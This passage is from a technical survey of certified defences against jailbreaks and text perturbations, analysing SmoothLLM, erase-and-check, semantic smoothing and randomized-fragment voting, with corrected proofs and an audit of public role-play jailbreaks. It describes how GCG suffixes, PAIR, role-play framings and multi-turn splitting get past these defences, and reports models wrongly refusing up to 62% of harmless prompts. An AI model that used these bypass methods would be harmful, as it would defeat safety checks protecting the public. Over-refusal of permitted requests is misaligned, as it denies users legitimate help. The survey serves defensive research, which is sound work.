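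Matching the old windows with the new ones gives a bound that holds. For ten matrices of equal norm, it is 3.5 times the published bound, so the smallest correct bound is between 1.5 and 3.5 times the published one. At 3.5 times, a lead of 1 would no longer certify any insertion, and neither would the lead of 2.7 above.

### Accuracy and speed

The tested classifiers are tiny, with a single convolution of 75,000 or 150,000 weights. For each data set, the table gives percentages for the version of LipsLev with the best certified robust accuracy at distance 1, using the published bound. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried every possible single edit and ran an attack that makes two edits.

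| Data set | Clean accuracy | Correct after every single edit | Certified at distance 1 | Correct under a two-edit attack | Certified at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

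The certified figures at distance 1 are below those from the exhaustive check, which doesn't rely on the theorem, so there is no sign that the error inflated the certified figures above the true values. No one has checked every pair of edits, so the same comparison can't be made at distance 2.

The exhaustive check has to test up to 85,686 variants of one AG-News text, and this number grows exponentially with edit distance. Interval bound propagation, an earlier method that tracks the highest and lowest value each number in the network can take, also had to run the first layers on all those variants and could not go beyond distance 1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe LipsLev as four to seven orders of magnitude faster, but by their published timings it is about 900 to 165,000 times faster, or three to five orders of magnitude.

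Enforcing smoothness greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2, the same architecture without the constraint reached 87.2% accuracy, but its bound was 129 and it certified no reviews. Enforcing a bound of 1, as LipsLev does, lowered accuracy to 66.6% and certified 7.2% of reviews. A third version, trained with a heavy penalty on the bound, gave almost every review the same label. It certified 55.7%, far more than LipsLev, because that label was correct for most of the reviews.

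### Word substitutions

Another approach limits the attacker to swapping words for synonyms. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, allow each word up to eight replacements with nearby embeddings, and any number of words can change at once. Their training penalises both the slope of the network and its curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. If $M_j$ bounds the slope in coordinate $j$ of the embeddings and $T_{jk}$ bounds the curvature, then a change $\delta$ moves an output $F$ by at most

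$$\sum_j M_j|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

This bound is correct, but its curvature term can't improve a certificate. $M_j$ already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself and adding the second only loosens it. A curvature term would help if the first sum used the actual slope at the input, which can be much smaller than $M_j$. Any benefit of the published method must therefore come from its effect on training.

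Bouri and colleagues report a gain of up to 23.4 points in "certified robust accuracy", from an older method's 67.3% to 90.7%, for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. They define this as accuracy under one attack, measured on questions the network had already classified correctly, so it isn't a certified figure. Accuracy without an attack fell from 72.8% to 63.3%. If the 67.3% uses the same definition, the share of all questions classified correctly under attack rose from about 49% to 57%.

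The bounds apply only to convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The method also requires the number of words to stay the same, so it doesn't cover an added suffix.

### From characters to a chatbot

Abad Rocamora and colleagues name tokenisers as one of the main obstacles to certifying larger models. Most chatbots use some form of byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges adjacent pairs according to a fixed list. A common word usually becomes one token, but a typo can block some of the merges and leave several fragments. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that random character changes altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words at the same rate. *TokSuite*, a 2025 comparison of tokenisers, found that those that keep whole words as tokens tend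 to be more vulnerable to such noise.

The bounds multiply, so if one character edit can change four tokens, a model certified against three token edits isn't certified against a single typo.

Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, proves that if every token in a list of $m$ merges is created before it is used, one character edit changes the token sequence by at most $(m+1)(m+2)/2$ token edits. GPT-2's list meets this condition and has 50,000 merges, which gives a limit of about 1.25 billion. No limit that depends only on $m$ can be much smaller, because Nidhögg also constructs lists for which one edit changes about $m^2/10$ tokens. In practice, GPT-2 first splits text into pieces, roughly at word boundaries, and merges only within each piece, so a typo usually affects only one word. But pieces have no maximum length, and an attacker can create a long one by typing a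 string without spaces.

Removing the tokeniser creates a different problem, because transformers do poorly on tasks that require reading single characters. Attention is also harder to bound than convolution, because an inserted character can affect every position rather than only the nearby windows. Researchers have designed attention layers with finite smoothness bounds in embedding distance, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider it difficult to extend them to edit distance.

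Randomized smoothing can certify a transformer without bounding its attention. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes many copies of a text, deletes tokens at random from each, classifies what remains and takes a vote. Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion. An inserted token then disappears from 90% of the copies, leaving them as they would have been without it, so the insertion can change the vote share by at most 10 percentage points. *CERT-ED* (2024) used one deletion rate for all texts, while *AdaptDel* adjusts the rate to the length of the text. These certificates count token edits, so they don't account for how a typo changes the tokenisation, and they hold with high probability rather than certainty.

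### Short prompts limit the radius

Longer texts are easier to certify. The AG-News texts that LipsLev certified at distance 1 averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest, probably because one edit changes the meaning of a long text less. But harmful requests can be very short, and a suffix can be longer than the request.

A certificate that covers an 80-character suffix added to a 60-character request needs a radius of at least 80 edits. But 80 edits can also turn the request into any text of up to 80 characters, so the system would have to refuse every prompt that short, including "Hello", however smooth the model is. A certificate limited to insertions avoids this problem because the request's characters all stay in the prompt, and Huang and colleagues' framework allows this restriction.

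Much smaller radii can also be too large, as with the questions about poisoning rats and guests. "How do I build a bomb?" is one character edit away from "How do I build a tomb?"

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes two kinds of error in image classifiers, changing the answer when the true label stays the same and keeping the answer when the true label changes. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls these "fickle" and "obstinate" errors in text classifiers, and trains against both. A certificate rules out only fickle errors, and it guarantees obstinate ones if its radius is too large.

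Paraphrases cause the opposite problem, because edit distance puts many versions of the same harmful request far apart.

### How often rewording changes a refusal

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studied harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They took 2,000 from existing tests, generated five paraphrases of each, and kept those that were harmless and similar in meaning but worded differently, which left about 10,000 prompts. They then ran nine models on these prompts with random sampling turned off.

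For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored each pair by the differences in token embeddings, token probabilities, and how predictable the whole prompt was under the model. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
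|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse equally often, but their confusion rates differ by a factor of about a hundred. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals are more consistent. The measure supports this only indirectly, because the score rises when the refused and accepted prompts differ more, and the accepted prompts don't have to be paraphrases of the refused one. The confusion rate therefore doesn't measure the share of paraphrases that flip a decision.

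*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) directly counts flips between safe and unsafe answers, using sets of five paraphrases of dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. In 25.4% of sets, some answers were safe and others unsafe. In another 21.4%, all five were unsafe, so consistent answers are not necessarily safe. Some flips may not be caused by wording. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision on 32% of 876 harmful prompts when only the random seed and sampling temperature varied.

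A model that stops refusing a harmful prompt after a rewording doesn't always give a harmful answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) swapped one alarming word in each harmful prompt for a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 8 to 20 percentage points across five Qwen3.5 models, but the share of answers that a separate model judged harmful rose by at most 2.6 points. The rewording may remove some of the harm. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that indirect phrasing sometimes turned a harmful request into an abstract question.

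*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained harm detectors to give paraphrases similar scores, which brought the scores much closer together. A certificate would also require an exact definition of which prompts count as paraphrases. Anonto and colleagues used a similarity score from another neural network, which an attacker might also be able to fool.

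## SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, which assume a form of attack

The two best-known jailbreak defences with a published guarantee, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, appeared in autumn 2023. Both wrap around an existing model, so neither requires retraining the model or bounding its Lipschitz constant. Their theorems instead assume that the attack consists of a harmful request plus some added text. Erase-and-check also assumes that the added text is short, while SmoothLLM assumes that the added text stops working once enough of its characters change.

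SmoothLLM and erase-and-check were designed mainly to counter one attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG uses a model's gradients to search for a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request.

### A vote over misspelled copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing a tenth of a GCG suffix's characters often cut the attack success rate by more than a factor of ten. SmoothLLM therefore makes $N$ copies of each incoming prompt and changes a share $q$ of the characters in each copy, by inserting random characters, swapping characters for random ones or overwriting one continuous patch. It applies this noise to the whole prompt because it has no information about whether there is a suffix or where it begins.

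The model then answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, the system returns one of those answers at random. Otherwise it returns one of the rest.

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time against the open model Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. With character swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1%. It also helped against PAIR, a semantic attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

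All these rates depend on the judge. For GCG, the judge was a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any answer containing none of them counted as a jailbreak. At high noise levels, the models often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words, and some judges counted that as a jailbreak.

Ten copies take ten times the computation, but they can run in parallel. Vicuna took about 4.2 seconds per prompt with ten copies and 3.7 with two. The loss of ability is more serious. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 62.1% with ten copies and 5% of characters swapped. Patches reduced accuracy less, to 70.3% with twenty copies.

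Robey and colleagues propose a variant that avoids most of this loss by answering the original prompt when the vote comes out as "no jailbreak". As described, this rule returns the harmful answer when a suffix works on the original prompt but fails on the altered copies. They report attack success rates of 0 to 2% for GCG, so the description can't be right, and the tested version presumably used a different rule.

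### The assumption behind SmoothLLM's guarantee

Suppose that a request $G$ followed by a suffix $S$ jailbreaks the model. Robey and colleagues call $S$ $k$-unstable if, for every string $S'$ of the same length, replacing $S$ with $S'$ makes the attack fail exactly when the two strings differ in at least $k$ positions. Under this assumption, the guarantee can be calculated from how often random changes alter at least $k$ positions in the suffix.

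Let the prompt have $m$ characters, $s$ of them in the suffix, and let SmoothLLM swap $M$ characters, drawing each replacement from an alphabet of $v$. The chance that exactly $i$ of the swaps land in the suffix is

$$p_i=\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}.$$

A random replacement matches the original character one time in $v$, so the chance that at least $k$ of those $i$ characters really change is

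$$r_i=\frac{1}{v^i}\sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}(v-1)^j.$$

An altered copy is safe if at least $k$ characters of its suffix change, which has probability

$$\alpha=\sum_{i\ge k}p_i\,r_i .$$

The published version of $p_i$ has $\binom{M}{i}$ where it should have $\binom{s}{i}$. The average Llama 2 attack has 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. With 10% of characters swapped, the published version gives less than 0.00002 for every $k$, while the corrected version gives about 0.99 for $k=5$.

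The defence succeeds if at least half of the $N$ copies are safe, which has probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, the vote succeeds 99.4% of the time. With $\alpha=0.4$, it succeeds only 37% of the time, and with twenty copies that falls to 24%. Adding copies lowers the rate here because a larger vote more reliably produces the more probable outcome.

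A small change in the attack separates these two values of $\alpha$. For the average Llama 2 prompt at 10% noise, $\alpha$ is about 0.8 if $k=8$ and about 0.4 if $k=10$. At $k=12$ it is about 0.1, and the vote succeeds less than 1% of the time. A suffix that tolerates four more typos therefore reduces the guaranteed success rate from near certainty to almost zero. The defender can add more noise, but Llama 2 already lost much of its accuracy on PIQA at 5%.

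The attacker chooses the suffix, and so chooses $k$. Robey and colleagues tested an attack aimed at SmoothLLM. Because GCG needs gradients and SmoothLLM has none, they optimised suffixes against a differentiable stand-in that smooths over tokens, then tried them on the real system. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is some evidence that noise-resistant suffixes are hard to find with GCG, but the test covers only one search method, and the theorem doesn't address how hard such suffixes are to find.

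Taken literally, the assumption is also almost certainly false. If an attacker can find two working suffixes of the same length for the same request, and they differ in $k$ or more positions, then neither is $k$-unstable. The definition also keeps the request $G$ fixed, while SmoothLLM's noise changes characters in $G$ as well, so the proof relies on the unstated assumption that changes to the request make no difference. These changes should usually help the defence, but the model could also answer a misspelled request that it would refuse if spelled correctly.

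The usual kind of certificate begins with a set of prompts and proves something about every prompt in it. SmoothLLM's theorem begins with the way an attack responds to noise, which nobody can verify for a prompt that has just arrived.

### Replacing the cliff with a curve

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured what happens as more characters change. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests against 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, then altered an increasing number of characters. If the attacks were $k$-unstable, success would drop to zero at some point. It decayed smoothly instead. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the success rate after $k$ changes fitted the curve

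$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013 .$$

The fitted curve falls to about 21% after one change, 4% after six and 2% after ten, and never drops below 1.3%. With patches, the curve falls more slowly and levels off at 4.3%. The curves for PAIR attacks generally fall more slowly than those for GCG attacks and level off higher, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute to PAIR's reliance on meaning instead of an exact string.

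They therefore call a suffix $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if an altered copy with at least $k$ changes in the suffix still jailbreaks the model with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives roughly the old assumption. The probability refers to SmoothLLM's actual noise, including changes to the request, so the new definition also closes the gap in the original proof. With $p_i$ as above, in its corrected form, the bound is

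$$\alpha\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i\ge k}p_i .$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants a 95% chance of stopping GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$. The curve drops below 5% at $k=6$. With 24 swaps in a prompt of 240 characters, 100 of which are the suffix, at least six swaps land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, although two would be enough by their formula.

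That is suspicious, and the problem is how they estimate $\varepsilon$. The definition concerns a single suffix, while the curve is an average over many. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any amount of noise and the other 95% never survive six changes. The average success rate is then 5%, so the method sets $\varepsilon=0.05$ and predicts that ten copies will let through about one attack in 50,000. But one attack in twenty would get through every time, because a noise-proof suffix succeeds on all ten copies. The fitted floor of 1.3% could come from a few such suffixes or from rare luck spread evenly over all of them, and we can't tell which from the averages.

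The revision also keeps the assumption that the attacker cannot see the random changes or adapt the suffix to them during a single call. More importantly, it assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones used to fit the curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the fit holds only for one pairing of model and attack, and that anyone deploying the method would have to repeat it. If an attacker starts selecting suffixes that resist noise, the curve changes and the old $\varepsilon$ no longer applies. The result is therefore a forecast from past attacks and can't rule out new ones.

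### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, make no assumption about fragility. Their procedure runs a harm detector, which they call a safety filter, on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ deleted tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

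The proof takes three lines:

1. The attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and appends a suffix of at most $d$ tokens.
2. One of the versions that the procedure checks has exactly those tokens deleted, so it is $P$ itself.
3. If the filter flags $P$, the procedure flags the attacked prompt.

The share of attacked requests that the procedure catches is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the bare requests, whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it. Measuring this certified accuracy only requires running the filter on ordinary harmful requests, without any attacks. The filter need not be smooth, because the proof does not depend on how its outputs differ between similar texts.

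Kumar and colleagues built two filters. Llama 2, prompted to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", flagged 92% of AdvBench's 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that they trained on 400 of those requests, flagged all of the remaining 120, though the figure often quoted for it is 99%. A perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible with a true accuracy of about 97.5%. The test requests also came from the same collection as the training ones, and the filter might catch fewer harmful requests written in a different style, which would lower the guarantee.

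When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter directly, a 20-token suffix got every harmful prompt past the filter when it was used without erase-and-check. Erase-and-check with the same filter catches every test request, whatever suffix of that length is added.

Erase-and-check flags a prompt if any shortened version looks harmful, which lets it certify longer suffixes than a majority vote could. Kumar and colleagues considered a version that, like randomized smoothing, uses a majority vote and flags a prompt only when most of the shortened versions look harmful. They prove that it could never certify a suffix longer than $d/2$ tokens, and the limit is lower for many requests because they soon stop looking harmful as tokens are erased from the end. Erase-and-check can require only one flag because its guarantee covers only harmful prompts that an attacker wants to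 pass off as harmless. It doesn't protect harmless prompts from being flagged.

### Cost and false alarms

For suffixes, the procedure needs $d+1$ runs of the filter, or 21 when $d=20$. To cover a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, Kumar and colleagues delete every possible block of up to $d$ tokens in turn, so the number of runs grows with the length of the prompt times $d$. With DistilBERT and blocks of up to 30 tokens, this took 0.3 seconds per prompt on one graphics card.

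If the attacker can scatter the added tokens through the prompt, the procedure has to try every subset. Checking them all took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. For a 15-token request with 20 tokens mixed in, there are more than three billion ways to choose which 20 to delete. Kumar and colleagues offer three faster versions that check only some of the deletions. The best caught over 94% of GCG suffixes after nine rounds of deletion, but none has a guarantee.

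Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The measured results for suffixes were much better, with the Llama 2 version passing at least 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version at least 98%. The errors are far from independent, and the DistilBERT filter's training included shortened harmless prompts labelled as harmless. However, the test prompts were easy requests written by ChatGPT, such as describing the life and contributions of Marie Curie.

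Harder prompts lead to false alarms that no amount of training can remove. For example, the question "What is the best way to shoot a person in low light without a flash?" begins with "What is the best way to shoot a person". If the filter flags the shorter question, as it probably should, erase-and-check must also flag the one about photography, because its guarantee covers any harmful request followed by a short suffix.

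A smaller gap arises because the theorem is stated in terms of tokens, but an attacker types text. Letters added directly to the last word of a request can merge with it into a single new token, and then deleting whole tokens cannot restore the original request. Deleting characters instead would fix this but require more checks.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of misspelling it

Random typos damage ordinary prompts and leave the meaning of a role-play attack mostly intact. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the typos with rewrites meant to preserve meaning. A language model corrects the spelling, changes the verb tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats the prompt. A small trained network chooses which of these seven to apply, and the system takes a majority vote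 over the answers, as SmoothLLM does.

How well a rewrite works depends on the attack. Correcting the spelling destroys a gibberish suffix but leaves a fluent role-play unchanged. Summarising may remove the fictional frame, but in the example that Ji and colleagues give, the summary keeps the story, the request for mail-fraud instructions and the demand that the answer begin with "Sure".

This method has no certificate because smoothing proofs depend on how much the altered copies of two similar inputs overlap, and nobody can calculate that overlap for paraphrases written by a language model. Two prompts that differ by one word could produce quite different sets of rewrites, so a safe vote on one does not guarantee a safe vote on the other. In the published version, however, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) report strong test results against both hand-written and automated jailbreaks.

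### An audit with public jailbreaks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested all three defences on attacks with no separable suffix. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the results they expected if that assumption failed. For SmoothLLM, they predicted that attacks would succeed at least as often as they did without the defence. For erase-and-check, they predicted that the attack success rate would stay the same however much of the prompt it deleted.

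SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 10% of the characters swapped in each copy. Erase-and-check deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
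| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 32 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 62.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 16.00 |

The mean rose from 13.33% to 15.17% under SmoothLLM, and it was 13.16% at every depth of erasure. Both results match the predictions, but it is less clear how much they show. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so any benefit could appear only in Phi-4 and Granite.

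The rise under SmoothLLM came from one model, Phi-4, which went from 24 successful attacks to 38, while the other five models together went from 56 to 53. In total there were 11 more successes among 600 conversations, which chance could easily produce. Pratap and colleagues report that the change in Phi-4 alone is statistically significant ($p\approx0.03$), but they did not correct for its being the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence. Their explanation is that typos leave the role-play's meaning intact but disturb the surface features that Phi-4's refusals depend on. If correct, this would be an example of noise in the request undoing a refusal. The explanation is plausible but they did not test it, though they note that it predicts a larger effect at higher noise levels.

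Erase-and-check only blocks prompts, so it can't make a model comply with something it would have refused. Yet in the erase-and-check column, successful attacks rose from 0 to 11 on DeepSeek and from 0 to 4 on Gemma. Something else must have caused these successes, perhaps random variation between runs, the judge, or a difference between the audit's implementation and the published procedure. If variation between runs can account for 11 successes in 100, it could also account for much of the rise on Phi-4. On the two models where the defence had something to block, successes fell from 80 to 63 out of 200, but the overall mean hides this drop because the unexplained successes offset it.

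Some of the detailed erase-and-check results are similarly puzzling. In 283 of the 1,800 runs, every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe, yet Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these runs as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the shortened versions, the published procedure would have blocked all 283 runs, including the 91 counted as missed.

The constant rate across depths is better evidence that these prompts aren't recognisable requests with text added at the end. Deleting up to half of a prompt, 198 tokens on average, caught nothing that deleting a tenth had missed.

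None of the prompts was tuned to the defences, so the audit doesn't measure what a determined attacker could do. The four zeros in the first column also don't mean that those models are safe. When Pratap and colleagues split harmful tasks over four turns of conversation, with a different defence in place, the attack succeeded against every model at least some of the time, and against DeepSeek in 75.7% of conversations.

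### A true theorem whose premise fails

The audit doesn't refute either theorem. A theorem is false if its premises can hold while its conclusion fails, as with the published LipsLev bound. A false theorem can certify a decision that an attacker can change. Fixing it requires a better proof or a larger bound, and SmoothLLM's misprinted formula needed that kind of repair.

Erase-and-check's theorem is true, but it doesn't cover the role-play prompts, and a better proof wouldn't change that. The options are to widen the set of attacks the theorem covers or to accept that the guarantee doesn't apply to these prompts.

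Pratap and colleagues put both defences in the same category, since each assumes that the harmful content sits in a limited region. But the two premises differ in whether someone deploying the defence can tell in advance which attacks it covers. Erase-and-check covers every prompt that consists of a request the filter flags and at most $d$ further tokens. That set can be described from the text and the filter alone, and it includes suffixes written by an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks that are fragile enough, and the only way to find out which those are is to attack the model.

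A defender can also deliberately enlarge the describable set of prompts that a defence covers. Pratap and colleagues print a prompt with a plain question about making an illegal drug in the middle of a long story about plane-crash survivors. Deleting from the end never isolates that question, because the story comes first. A system that ran its filter on every continuous stretch of the prompt would isolate it, and would catch any prompt that contains a flagged request word for word, however much text surrounds it. A 400-token prompt would need about 80,000 checks. The system would also block any news report, novel or court judgment that quotes such a request, and would still miss a story that asks for the same thing in other words.

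## Guarantees for generated answers from token sampling and embedding noise

SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on how fragile an attack is, which nobody can tell from the prompt. Several methods published in 2026 instead assume a limit on how many tokens the attacker can change, and most assume nothing about how the attack responds to noise. The simplest gives the model only a few randomly chosen tokens in each run, so most runs include none of the changed tokens when the change is small.

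### Voting over random fragments

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. The method assumes that the attacker can't change the template around a request, such as the developer's instructions. In each run, the model can attend to the whole template but only to a random $k$ of the request's $N$ tokens. The other tokens stay in place because deleting them would shift the rest. Each run ends in refusal or compliance, and the system goes with the majority. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) had already used a vote over randomly masked text.

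Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ of the tokens. A run that keeps none of them is identical to a run on the original prompt. The number of altered tokens in a random sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and the chance of drawing none is

$$\rho=\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Let $p$ be the share of runs on the original prompt that end in refusal. In the worst case, every run that sees an altered token complies, which lowers the share of refusals by at most $1-\rho$. Refusal therefore keeps its majority if

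$$p-(1-\rho)>\tfrac12 .$$

This holds for any model, however abruptly its answers change. The table gives values for $N=50$ and $k=10$. The last column gives the number of sampled runs needed to establish the required share at 99.9% confidence, if every run is a refusal.

| Tokens changed | Chance that a run misses them all | Refusals needed on the original prompt | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
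| 1 | 0.800 | more than 70.0% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.637 | more than 86.3% | 47 |
| 3 | 0.504 | more than 99.6% | 1,689 |
| 4 | 0.397 | impossible | – |

The certified radius is at most 3, even for a model that refuses every fragment. A smaller $k$ would raise this limit but give the model less text to work with.

Ordinary models often misread fragments of prompts, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune their model on fragments. For each training prompt, they keep a random number $k$ of tokens, hide the rest and train the model to give the right safety label or refusal from what remains. They use 80% of AdvBench as the harmful training requests.

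A radius of even 1 requires $k$ to be less than half of $N$, so any given word is missing from most runs. Most runs on the question about poisoning guests therefore lack the word "guests" and look exactly like runs on the question about rats. Training can't remove this difficulty, because a model that learns to refuse on those fragments will refuse both questions.

### What the Llama-3 results certify

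On Llama-3-8B, keeping 70% of the tokens cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It also cut the success rates of two other automated attacks, TAP from 68.9% to 0.8% and AutoDAN from 72.1% to 1.5%. Cheng and colleagues report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens on the GCG prompts. They also report a "benign accuracy" of 94.1%, compared with 96.5% without the defence and 74.3% for SmoothLLM.

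The attack success rates are good test results, but the certified radii are wrong because the published theorem uses a weaker condition than its proof derives. The proof requires refusal's lead over compliance to exceed $2(1-\rho)$, while the theorem requires only a lead above $1-2\rho$. Suppose a request has ten tokens, each run keeps seven, and the model refuses every fragment of the original but complies whenever a fragment contains a particular trigger word. If an attacker swaps in that word, it appears in 70% of the runs, so compliance wins the vote. The published condition still certifies the request against one change, because refusal's lead on the original request is 1 and the condition requires only 0.4.

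The table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius the proof allows for a perfect model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and guessing scores 25% on it.

| Share of tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
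| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |

At the recommended setting of 70%, the certificate therefore covers no change. The reported average of 14.6 doesn't follow from the published formula either, since the formula gives at most 7 with the 100,000 runs per prompt and 99.9% confidence that Cheng and colleagues describe.

The 94.1% is also hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues define benign accuracy as accuracy on MMLU, but they report 67.9% on MMLU at the same setting, so the two numbers must measure different things. The MMLU results suggest that hiding 30% of the tokens reduces ability only slightly. A setting that can certify even one change reduces it much more, since accuracy is down to 56.1% when the model sees only 30% of the tokens.

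Cheng and colleagues call the certificate "deterministic". The formula for $\rho$ is exact, but the vote share is an estimate, and at 99.9% confidence up to one certificate in a thousand may rest on an overestimate. Removing the chance of error would require running the model on all 10 billion ways to choose 10 tokens from 50. A fixed partition would need far fewer runs. If the system always divides the 50 positions into the same five groups of ten and runs the model once on each, without random sampling of its output, two altered tokens can affect at most two groups. If the model refuses on all five groups of the original prompt, it still refuses on at least three after the attack. This certifies a radius of 2 with five runs and no statistical error.

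The 100,000 runs also take a lot of computation. The full set of certificates took about 450 GPU hours. The reported time per prompt is only 1.95 seconds, up from 0.85 without the defence, but that presumably reflects far fewer runs.

### Adding noise to the embeddings

A certificate that only counts altered tokens treats a change of capitalisation the same as a change to an unrelated word. Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing (DCRS), from the 2026 ICML paper *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, keeps a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its certificate depends on both the number of altered tokens and how far their embeddings move. An earlier defence, from *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), also added noise to embeddings and combined the noisy copies as it generated each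 token, but the evidence for it came from experiments.

A simple bound shows how the two kinds of randomness can work together. Runs that miss every altered token behave as before. In the others, the attack shifts the cloud of noisy embeddings by at most $d$, the Euclidean length of the whole change. Between two Gaussian clouds that far apart, no model's refusal rate can differ by more than $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$, with $\Phi$ and $\sigma$ as in the image theorem. The share of refusals therefore falls by at most

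$$(1-\rho)\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right].$$

With $N=50$, $k=10$, embeddings of length 1 and noise with $\sigma=0.2$, an attacker who swaps four tokens for near neighbours, each 0.2 away, gives $d=0.4$ and lowers the share by at most 0.41. A model that refuses on more than 91.2% of the noisy fragments is therefore safe from this change, and counting alone could never guarantee this. But if the attacker swaps in four unrelated tokens, each about 1.4 from the original, then $d=2.8$, so the bracket is practically 1 and the noise adds nothing to the guarantee from counting.

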